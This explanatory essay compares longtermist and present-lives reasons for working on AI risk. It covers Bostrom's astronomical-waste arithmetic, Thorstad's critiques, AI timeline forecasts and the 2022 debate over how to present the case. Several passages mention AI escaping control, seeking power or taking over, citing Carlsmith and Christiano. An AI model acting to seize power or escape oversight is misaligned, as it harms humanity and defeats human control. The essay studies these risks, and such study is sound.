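# Longtermist and near-term catastrophe justifications for working on AI risk

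## Background: two reasons to prevent an AI catastrophe

If an AI system escaped human control and caused human extinction, more than eight billion people would die. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and humanity might otherwise have lasted millions of years. These are separate reasons to prevent the same catastrophe. People who work on AI risk have disagreed about which reason to put first, and about whether either is enough on its own.

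The future-value argument for reducing AI risk is that a catastrophe would prevent a vast number of good future lives. The present-lives argument is that a catastrophe could kill people who are alive now. A person can accept both, and many do, but the arguments rest on different premises. Some people hold a person-affecting view, on which what matters is how people fare who exist or will exist anyway, so adding happy people is not in itself a benefit. They can regard extinction as terrible for everyone who dies in it without counting the absence of later generations as a further loss. Their reason to reduce AI risk would then come almost entirely from the present-lives argument.

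The near-term argument also fits methods that governments already use. When a transport ministry decides whether a safer road junction is worth the money, it applies a value of a statistical life, the sum it assigns to preventing one expected death. Economists derive that sum from what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. The method doesn't require putting a value on people who may never exist. Whether either argument persuades the public is a separate question. Researchers study it with message tests, which are surveys or experiments that compare how people respond to different wordings of a case.

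### Longtermism and existential risk

According to *'Longtermism'* (Steele, 2022), the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017. He later distinguished it from strong longtermism, and restated the difference in 2022 in a reply to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. In MacAskill's wording, longtermism makes protecting future generations' interests *a* key moral priority of our time, while strong longtermism makes it *the* key moral priority. Only the strong version requires ranking the distant future above, rather than alongside, problems such as poverty or disease. MacAskill wrote that he was more confident of the weaker claim and preferred to promote it. He thought this made little practical difference, because for now strong longtermism mostly recommends the same actions.

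Much of this discussion took place within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. The reference entry on longtermism at the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, divides the view into three claims: future people matter morally; the vast majority of people who will ever exist will live in the future, unless intelligent life from Earth dies out early; and people alive today can predictably affect whether those future people exist and how well they live. The future-value argument relies on all three claims, and the present-lives argument attracts people who doubt one of them largely because it relies on none.

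An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasted such outcomes with disasters from which humanity could recover, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term for the risk of a worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity recovers. Some authors set a minimum number of deaths for it.

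Alexander's title, "longtermism versus existential risk", is a convenient but misleading name for the dispute. Bostrom's definition of existential risk already refers to humanity's long-term potential, so someone who warns of existential risk without mentioning longtermism is still appealing to humanity's long-term future. Van der Merwe and Stafforini (2022) raised this point within weeks of the post, in issue #1 of their newsletter *Future Matters*. They read both terms as expressing the idea that most of what matters lies in the far future. "Existential risk" draws attention to the threats, which lie disproportionately in the near future, and "longtermism" to the value under threat. They added that Alexander might have meant only the risk of human extinction. That seems the most likely reading, since he wanted to warn people that they and everyone they knew could die.

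The longtermist and near-term justifications are different reasons to prevent the same catastrophe. The term "longtermist" conflates when a disaster happens with when the lives it costs would have been lived. An AI takeover in 2035 would happen soon, but its losses would continue indefinitely. For this reason, longtermist funders often support work with a short horizon. Alexander observed that the average biosecurity project that longtermist funds supported in 2022 aimed to prevent pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years.

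The two reasons overlap completely only for extinction. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference entry on a site for AI safety research, lists permanent global totalitarianism as another example of an existential catastrophe. Such a regime might take hold without mass killing. It would then be a near-total loss under the future-value argument but would barely matter under the present-lives argument, which is about deaths. A pandemic that killed a billion people but left civilisation able to rebuild would matter much more under the present-lives argument than under the future-value argument.

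### Three meanings of "near-term"

The phrase "near-term" is as confusing as "existential". In discussions of AI, it can refer to a catastrophe that the speaker expects soon, say within twenty years. This sense is the one relevant to the present-lives argument.

"Near-term" can also refer to harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud or lost work. Critics who want more attention for "near-term AI issues" usually mean these. A person may care a great deal about a biased hiring system and think extinction from AI is absurd, or worry about extinction and care little about biased hiring. The present-lives argument concerns a future catastrophe, so evidence about present harms supports it only to the extent that those harms indicate whether people can control more capable systems.

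Effective altruists also use "neartermist" for priorities chosen for their effects on present or near-future beings, often global health or animal welfare. A neartermist donor typically buys malaria nets or campaigns against battery cages. The label fits the present-lives argument awkwardly. Someone who works on AI risk purely to keep living people from dying shares the malaria donor's concern for people now alive, but colleagues would probably call the work longtermist because of its subject.

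### Institutions and events

Three organisations recur in the history of the dispute. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to figures relayed by van der Merwe and Stafforini, it accounted for about 80% of longtermist grantmaking in the years before 2022, while devoting only about a fifth of its budget to it. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, planned to give at least $100 million in 2022, enough to make it immediately the second-largest longtermist funder. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, and is named after the number of hours in a typical working life.

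The main events before the 2022 debate were these:

- 2003: In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates how many future lives humanity would forfeit by delaying the settlement of space, or by dying out first.
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in part to study existential risks.
- 2011: 80,000 Hours begins its work.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* takes the case for AI risk to a general readership.
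- 2017: MacAskill coins "longtermism".
- 2020: The philosopher Toby Ord publishes *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulates a long forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.
- February 2022: The FTX Future Fund opens, and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda posts an argument for leading with the danger itself and leaving longtermism aside.
- April 2022: Alexander posts a similar argument.

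### When dangerous AI might arrive

Cotra's forecast belongs on that list because the present-lives argument depends on dangerous AI arriving within the lifetimes of people now alive. If everyone knew that no AI system could threaten humanity before 2150, the present-lives argument would fail, because hardly anyone alive today would still be living then. The future-value argument would be almost as strong as before, since nearly all the lives at stake would still come after that date, although the work would be less urgent.

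A person's risk of being killed by dangerous AI is roughly the chance that it arrives during their lifetime multiplied by the chance that it then kills them. With hypothetical figures of 50% and 10%, the risk is 5%. If dangerous AI is instead expected so much later that the person has only a 5% chance of living to see it, the risk falls to 0.5%, even though the chance that it kills them once it arrives is still 10%.

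In her 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She used the human brain and other biological quantities as guides, then estimated when developers could afford that much computation. In 2022, Alexander quoted her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Someone aged 30 in 2022 would turn 60 in 2052, so these estimates gave some support to the argument for preventing an AI catastrophe for the sake of people already alive.

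Cotra's forecast was not very secure, because other methods gave quite different dates. Epoch AI, a research group, compared her report with other forecasts in a table. The forecasting site Metaculus reached even odds at 2039. A model based on the track record of other ambitious research goals did not reach even odds before 2100, and a weighted average of the model-based forecasts reached them in 2089, when most adults of 2022 would be dead. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expected a much earlier date. His median had moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2029 by August 2021, according to his group, the AI Futures Project, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

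Since then, the early dates have gained support. In 2022, Cotra moved her own estimate to about 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says she got most of the premises right but treats a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible. It says current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

In November 2026 several leading forecasters revised their forecasts again, after METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined how far the developer Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before, and that automation by AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra,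 who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, herself inferred that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Outsiders cannot fully check whether AI caused the faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative.

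Five days later Kokotajlo's group published its revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of the superhuman researcher before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was a little more cautious, putting the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat under one half. He also reported that Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, saw a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months.

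In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks these people updated too fast. He points out that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, and doesn't show whether automated research would quickly produce AI that beats experts at everything else. He also doubts that AI explains most of the speed-up. Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as well, and staff reports of working twelve times faster are hard to reconcile with a survey at OpenAI. The median researcher in that survey would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier AI instead of an older model, which Tadepalli calculates would imply that AI made researchers only about 1.3 times faster. These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but they don't suggest it is sixty years away, and the present-lives argument doesn't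 depend on a 2027 arrival.

Larger panels give later dates. In April and May 2026, before METR's findings, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Even these forecasts may underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated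 progress the most, though AI experts had underestimated it too.

A child born in 2026 will be 24 in 2050. Under both the slow and fast forecasts, a large share of people now alive have a substantial chance of seeing AI of this kind, a claim that was much less well supported in 2022. But these are forecasts of when a capability will arrive. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capable system from the point at which humans can no longer change course, from a visible takeover, and from everyone's death. The present-lives argument depends on when everyone would die, and on whether that ever happens.

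## The argument from the value of the future

The future-value argument, which depends much less on dates, goes back to a thought experiment in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war. He expected most people to think the opposite, since the first war accounts for nearly all the deaths. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the surviving 1% rebuilt, almost all of human history would still be to come.

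To give a reason for working on AI, the argument adds two premises to the three longtermist claims about future people's moral importance, their numbers and our influence on them. The first is that future lives would be good on the whole. The second is that the absence of those lives would be a moral loss, even though nobody would be around to miss them.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people the future could hold. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and that an advanced civilisation could use each star to power 10⁴² computer operations a second. Simulating one human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. These figures imply 10³⁸ minds at any one time, so every century of delay in settling the supercluster forfeits roughly 10³⁸ potential lives. If the future held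 only biological humans, ten billion to a star, each second of delay would still forfeit more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though the argument seems to favour hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

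In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which quotes Parfit's passage in full, Bostrom showed that the argument needs neither space travel nor digital minds. The calculation is short:

- A billion people at a time, for a billion years, live 10¹⁸ years between them.
- At a hundred years each, that makes 10¹⁶ lives.
- One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸.
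- 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives.

By this argument, reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would do as much expected good as saving a hundred million lives for certain. Expected good is the good done in each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability and added together.

Bostrom then repeated the calculation with digital minds spread through space, for which his lower bound was 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure had only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives (10²⁰). His inputs multiply to 10³⁰ (10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰), so he understated his own result by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't change his conclusion, which could mean either that the argument is very robust or, as critics have tended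 to suspect, that something is wrong with the method.

Bostrom drew from these numbers a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He proposed it as a guide for impersonal altruism and accepted that other moral ends exist. This limit matters because a government that followed the rule literally could demand almost any sacrifice from its citizens.

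### What a hundred dollars buys

Bostrom's calculations show how much a tiny reduction in risk would be worth, but not that anyone can achieve one. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) tried to estimate what such a reduction would cost. They defend the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as everything from about a century from now onwards.

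"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses malaria bed nets as its benchmark for doing good now. Nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. The paper then uses three estimates of how many people are still to come. The main one, 10²⁴, gives some weight to space settlement and digital minds. The lowest, 10¹⁴, counts only people on Earth and assumes ten billion per century for a million years.

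| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing AI risk | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets (near-term benefit) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The AI row comes from two guesses by Greaves and MacAskill. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, which they consider highly conservative because the median estimate in surveys is 5%. They also suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Multiplying the two lower bounds gives a reduction in the chance of catastrophe of one in 100,000 per $1 billion, or one in a trillion per $100.

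On the smallest estimate of the future's size, AI is the only one of the three risks where spending saves more lives per dollar than bed nets, by a factor of 4,000, but it also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative data exist on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They calculate that if the risk were only 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, $100 would save 0.001 lives on the smallest estimate, fewer than bed nets would save. They call that combination unreasonable but admit that the matter is contentious. Their claim also assumes a world that spends very little on the problem. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

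Longtermists also argue that some present actions could have effects that don't fade away, as the effects of most actions do. They look for states of the world that tend to last once entered. Extinction is the obvious example, and rule by a superintelligent AI could be another, since such a system could copy itself, watch everything and never age. If the world is about to settle into one such state or another, a small influence on which one it enters has consequences for as long as that state lasts.

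### Ord's other grounds

In *The Precipice*, Ord accepts the argument from the size of the future and adds several others. One is the present-lives argument, that an existential catastrophe could kill everyone alive. Another is that each generation inherits knowledge, institutions and unfinished projects from earlier ones, so a generation that let humanity end would betray the past and break a partnership that has lasted thousands of years. Ord also appeals to virtue. He treats humanity as if it were a single young person, whose recklessness with its own survival shows a lack of prudence and patience. Finally, humans may be the only beings in the universe capable of moral reasoning, which would make their extinction significant beyond what it meant for them.

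The appeals to the past, to virtue and to humanity's place in the universe don't depend on the number of future people, so a person can reject Bostrom's arithmetic entirely and still find them persuasive. These appeals can support the view that extinction would be much worse than the sum of the deaths, but they don't measure how much worse, so they can't show how many bed nets it would be right to give up to prevent it.

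### Whether missing people count

People who hold a person-affecting view reject the premise that the absence of later generations is a loss. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, on this view, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a huge disaster, but in "the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important without overriding everything else. He added that if some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from very advanced technology, they have a stake in its arriving quickly as well as safely, a point he took up again in a 2026 paper.

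Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on contested views about population. They reply that AI differs from asteroids. An AI that seized power might go on to fill the galaxy with digital workers, and so might a dictator who used AI to make his rule permanent. If those workers were conscious, a vast population would exist in any case, and work on AI would affect how well its members lived. Most theories of population ethics count that as important. The exceptions are "narrow" person-affecting views, on which two futures that contain different individuals cannot be compared. Greaves and MacAskill find such views implausible for that reason. They give the same reply to the worry that future lives might be bad on balance. In that case preventing extinction would do harm, but improving a future that would happen anyway would still do good.

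The reply works, but it no longer concerns whether humanity survives, so it can't rely on Parfit's comparison. It also depends on AI systems being capable of welfare and on today's safety work improving that welfare. Research that makes AI systems follow human intentions doesn't obviously do so.

Another way to resist the argument is to accept that future people count but to give them less weight by discounting the future. If a good next year matters 99.99% as much as the same good this year, Riedener calculates in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, people today matter more than 10⁴³ times as much as people in a million years. Greaves and MacAskill agree that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument. Few philosophers accept such a discount, and Riedener, who opposes strong longtermism, illustrates why. If the universe froze at midnight for a thousand years, without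 anyone noticing, and then carried on, you would have no less reason to buy your partner a present for a birthday tomorrow.

Saying that we owe more to people close to us also does little to weaken the argument, because we still owe a good deal to complete strangers, and the future could contain a quadrillion of them. Riedener's own objection is that lives in the distant future would be too unlike ours for us to appreciate properly. Ord himself thinks our descendants might discover "entirely new categories of value, completely unknown to us". Riedener argues that our lives would be less authentic and less meaningful if we organised them around goods we cannot understand. This is a reason not to let the far future completely dominate present concerns, though he still thinks people should do much more for it than they do.

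### How long the future would last

David Thorstad, a philosopher who later edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, accepts nearly all the ethics for the sake of argument but disputes the calculations. His *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) starts with Bostrom's reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, which in Bostrom's calculation applies to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must fall below about two in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million; his equation yields 1.8.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%, around 100,000 times higher. Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction therefore requires a very large cut in the risk per century, sustained for ten million centuries by people over whom the present generation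 has little influence.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning all the other catastrophes that could end humanity even if this one doesn't. Suppose that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the whole series gives the expected number of centuries to come:

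(1 − *r*) / *r*

With a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected future lasts 0.8 / 0.2, or four centuries. At Bostrom's billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives falls from 10¹⁶ to four billion. With a risk of 1% it is about 10¹¹, and with 0.1% about 10¹².

If Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk applies to this century alone, and the risk is a constant 20% per century, the reduction saves an expected 50 lives rather than a hundred million. Getting through the century secures its own billion lives and, on average, four billion afterwards, and five billion times 10⁻⁸ is 50.

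Background risk also makes real projects look much less cost-effective. Thorstad re-ran a well-known calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie about a $250 billion programme against biological threats. In one of their models, the programme cost $18–50 per year of life saved. If background risk is 20% and the programme improves safety only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

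Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI holds up better. With ten billion people per century and a constant 20% risk, the same formula gives 0.05 lives per $100, still twice the figure for bed nets. But the bed net figure is measured and the AI figure is a guess, so a twofold difference doesn't justify putting AI risk before everything else.

In a companion paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that a higher existential risk does not make reducing it more valuable, although people who want more work on the problem usually stress how high the risk is. In his simplest model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. If the reduction is instead a fixed number of percentage points, a higher starting risk makes it worth less, because the people it saves are more likely to die in a later catastrophe. Assuming that each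 century will be better than the last raises these values only to a limited extent. Even if value grows with the square of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth four and a half times the present century.

Longtermists reply that the risk won't stay constant. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to manage them. If it survives the next few centuries, the danger will drop to a very low level and stay there. This would restore the large value of reducing risk now. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in a million per century from then on. Surviving this century would then secure an expected million centuries, and Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk would be worth ten million lives instead of fifty. Even if the hypothesis had only a 1% chance of being true,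 the reduction would still be worth 100,000 lives in expectation.

The hypothesis is a large claim, and Thorstad thinks it is poorly supported. Its defenders have proposed several ways it could come true. Settlements on other planets would make humanity harder to wipe out. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggested that richer and cleverer societies would spend more on staying alive. A superintelligent AI under human control might guard against the remaining threats. People who expect AI to kill everyone can consistently rely on this AI mechanism, because the calculation depends on how safe the world would be if humanity survived the dangerous period. In many of the worlds where it did, people would have learned to control very powerful AI.

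Another reply doesn't depend on lasting safety. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that a space civilisation doomed to destroy itself after 10,000 years might still create enormous value in that time, for instance by supporting great numbers of happy digital minds. This makes the argument depend less on how long the future lasts and more on how quickly a civilisation could create value.

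### How many people there would be

The third mistake Thorstad identifies is that longtermists tend to estimate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, rather than how many are likely to live, as demographers do. The global fertility rate has fallen from over 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and most rich countries have been below replacement for decades. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if fertility settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, even without a catastrophe, compared with the 50 million billion MacAskill pictured.

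A projection that assumes present family sizes will persist for two thousand years also deserves suspicion, and Thorstad invites readers to doubt it. He grants that digital populations could avoid this trend, since their makers could design them to grow. The larger estimates of future population were always based mostly on digital minds, so anyone who took those estimates seriously before has little reason to stop.

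Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use population models to challenge Parfit's comparison. Parfit assumed that the surviving 1% would recover, but that would depend on how many children they had, which economists model in different ways. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, grow richer and raise more children until the population recovers. If social norms fix family size instead, a war that kills half of humanity halves the population permanently. In the Barro–Becker model, the standard economic account of modern fertility, a shortage of workers raises wages, so parents give up more earnings when they spend time on children. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration of this model, a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people eventually shrinks the population by an even larger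 proportion.

Parfit's ranking could reverse if a war killed 99% of people and the population stayed at 1% of its former size permanently. That war would already have eliminated 99% of the future, and killing the survivors would eliminate only the remaining 1%.

Alexandrie and Eden then apply the same logic to saving lives. Saving someone with a bed net and giving their community the average person's share of the world's capital would cost about $45,000 in total. This should permanently increase the population by the same proportion as it does today. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future people, $100 spent this way adds 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives. That is over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics, but only about a quarter of their figure for AI, which Alexandrie and Eden leave out of the comparison.

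Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the number literally, because it requires the Barro–Becker model to hold indefinitely. A longtermist can go further and argue that a future with 10²⁴ people is probably one in which minds multiply until they run short of energy or space. Populations do recover under such Malthusian conditions, and Alexandrie and Eden accept that advanced AI might create those conditions. Their challenge still suggests that extinction may not be the only permanent loss, but a longtermist can accept that without caring any less about the future.

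### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Each of these defences assigns some probability to a huge future and relies on the size of that future to make the expected value large. Many people stop trusting the method at this point. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call the willingness to accept every gamble of this kind "fanaticism". Greaves and MacAskill regard it as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

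They answer first that the alternatives are worse. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas considered a sequence of gambles that starts with a modest benefit for certain, where each step makes the prize vastly larger and only slightly less likely. They showed that anyone with consistent preferences who refuses the final gamble must refuse some step in the sequence, however large the improvement in the prize, which also seems strange.

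Their second answer is that the chances involved aren't so small. On their figures, $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, and people sensibly wear cycle helmets to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death. This is persuasive for a society but less so for a donor who gives $10,000, which on the same figures lowers the risk by only one in ten billion. However, a small donor to any effort to prevent a single large disaster will probably make no difference, whether the disaster would kill people now or in the future. The future-value argument also relies on a second small chance, that the future will be astronomically large, but the 10¹⁴ estimate shows how strong the case can be without it.

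The most persistent doubt is whether anyone can tell if their actions will make the long-run future better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of hastening the scientific revolution. They answer that funding AI safety is at least somewhat more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous, and that nobody can do better than act on the best estimate available. Thorstad responds to this kind of confidence by arguing that if the leading calculations overlooked three factors, each of which could change the result by orders of magnitude, there are probably others that nobody has found yet.

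## The 2022 debate over which reason to give first

In February 2022, Neel Nanda argued that newcomers to AI risk shouldn't have to settle any of these questions about the far future. He worked full time on AI safety and had recently joined Anthropic, but he was giving his own opinions. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and cared significantly more about people alive now than about people in the distant future. He thought these disagreements with other effective altruists made basically no difference to what he should do. Yet the movement's introductory talks and courses kept presenting beginners with strong longtermism and Bostrom's astronomical waste argument.

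Nanda, in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, proposed starting instead from two factual claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that a biological disaster such as an engineered pandemic has at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. He thought these were enough to justify most of what effective altruists recommended. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%, well above the 1% in his claim.

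Nanda admitted that both claims are "really weird" and wrote that newcomers were right to doubt them, so he wanted to ask people to accept as little else as possible. Each further premise is another claim that a listener might reject. If half of an audience would accept each of three unrelated claims, only about an eighth would accept all three.

Nanda argued for the 1% without mentioning future generations. Evolution produced human intelligence even though brains use a lot of energy and have to fit through the birth canal, he reasoned, so engineers without those limits might well go further. Gorillas survive mainly because humans want them to, and humans could end up in the same position. Relying on a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, he argued that a highly capable system that made plans and understood how power works might have an incentive to take power from people. He also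 thought such a system could arrive fairly soon. AI research was less than 70 years old, and he estimated that one approach replaces another every 10 to 30 years, so even if deep learning failed, researchers had time to find something better within his lifetime.

A 1% threshold also avoids most of the problems with acting on tiny probabilities. People who would never bet on one chance in a trillion still expect engineers to keep the failure rate of bridges and aircraft far below one in a thousand. But a commenter on the forum version of the post objected that a 1% danger is a reason to act only if someone has a good plan for reducing it. Many people in the field thought that careless work could increase the danger.

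Nanda acknowledged that a course built on his two claims might teach people to work on AI and pandemics without teaching them to compare problems and change their minds. A movement that grew out of such a course might then miss the next important cause. He accepted that tradeoff for introductory material and hoped people would learn those habits afterwards.

Alexander reached much the same conclusion in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, posted on 6 April. He had read Nanda's post but had not noticed how similar his own was, and when a commenter pointed this out he apologised for "accidentally plagiarizing him".

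Alexander objected to the branding. The Long-Term Future Fund, the FTX Future Fund and MacAskill's forthcoming book *What We Owe the Future* all had "future" in their names. He thought this wasted advocates' strongest argument, that AI might kill anyone now under about 50, along with everyone they knew. Advocates instead began many conversations by asking people to value their descendants in the year 30,000 exactly as much as themselves.

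Besides vividness, Alexander considered the objections that each opening invites. If an advocate opens with the danger, listeners object that the danger is small, which he thought was the objection most worth discussing. If the advocate opens with the distant future, they ask whether anyone can predictably affect the year 30,000, which he considered a tangent. They may also complain that longtermists lack feeling for people who are suffering now. His advice to open with the danger was for conversations with non-philosophers, and he thought that philosophers who really were motivated by longtermism should say so. Future Matters summarised him as worrying that longtermism might be a worse brand, though not necessarily a worse philosophy.

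People who ran or took the introductory courses gave conflicting reports. One commenter knew many students and organisers who had serious reservations about longtermism as a philosophy but none about the practical goal of surviving the next hundred years. Another had just finished an eight-week course, got stuck on the longtermism material and begun to wonder whether effective altruism was for them. Others found that newcomers easily accepted the basic idea of longtermism but resisted the claim that AI might kill them. All of these students had chosen to take a course on doing good, so their reactions are a poor guide to anyone else's.

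The debate often treated three questions as one: which reason persuades people, which reason is true, and which reason will keep people acting well when the facts change. Nanda was describing what follows if the danger is real when he wrote that moral philosophy made no difference to his work, but his comments about losing listeners were advice on teaching. Either point could be right even if the other was wrong.

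### From "everyone" to one person

In July, *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022) put a number on the risk in Alexander's line about dying. The pseudonymous writer compared the risk from AI with every ordinary cause of death for a 23-year-old man in Britain over the following 30 years. The estimate used Cotra's forecast for the chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive in each year, and Carlsmith's report for the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did, which was 7.9%. These gave a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI by 2052, against 5.3% from natural causes in the official mortality tables. If the man did die within the 30 years, the chance that AI would be the reason was 3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3), or 41%.

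No single ordinary cause accounts for more than a quarter of those deaths, or about 1.3%, so by this estimate AI is the most likely single cause. The 41% sounds more dramatic than it should because it applies only if he dies young, which is unlikely. It is also very uncertain. A commenter calculated that the share could be anywhere from 6% to 87% if the AI figure were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Another raised a serious problem for an argument about deaths, pointing out that Carlsmith was mainly estimating the chance that humanity loses control of its future, which might leave many people alive.

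AISafetyIsNotLongtermist conceded much of this, including that almost everyone who had made careful estimates was already inclined to take AI risk seriously. The post was meant to show that AI safety matters to living people, but its author doubted that this alone made it the top priority. The author thought it probably would be the top priority for someone who valued the long-term future at two to ten times the present, and that a factor of 10³⁰ wasn't needed.

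Some readers found the post upsetting. One worried about the mental health of young effective altruists who dwelt on their own deaths. Another worried that personal fear makes people less imaginative and worse at choosing projects. The author had hesitated to publish the post for this reason.

In August, the journalist Matthew Yglesias brought the argument to a wider readership with *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, an essay in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He contrasted AI with effective altruism's older causes. When effective altruists urged people to fund malaria charities rather than an aquarium, they were challenging donors' values, since nobody disputed that public health programmes save more lives than aquariums. He thought the dispute over AI was factual. If AI were likely to kill everyone within 20 to 40 years, even someone who cared only about her own family, or only about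 fish, would want to stop it.

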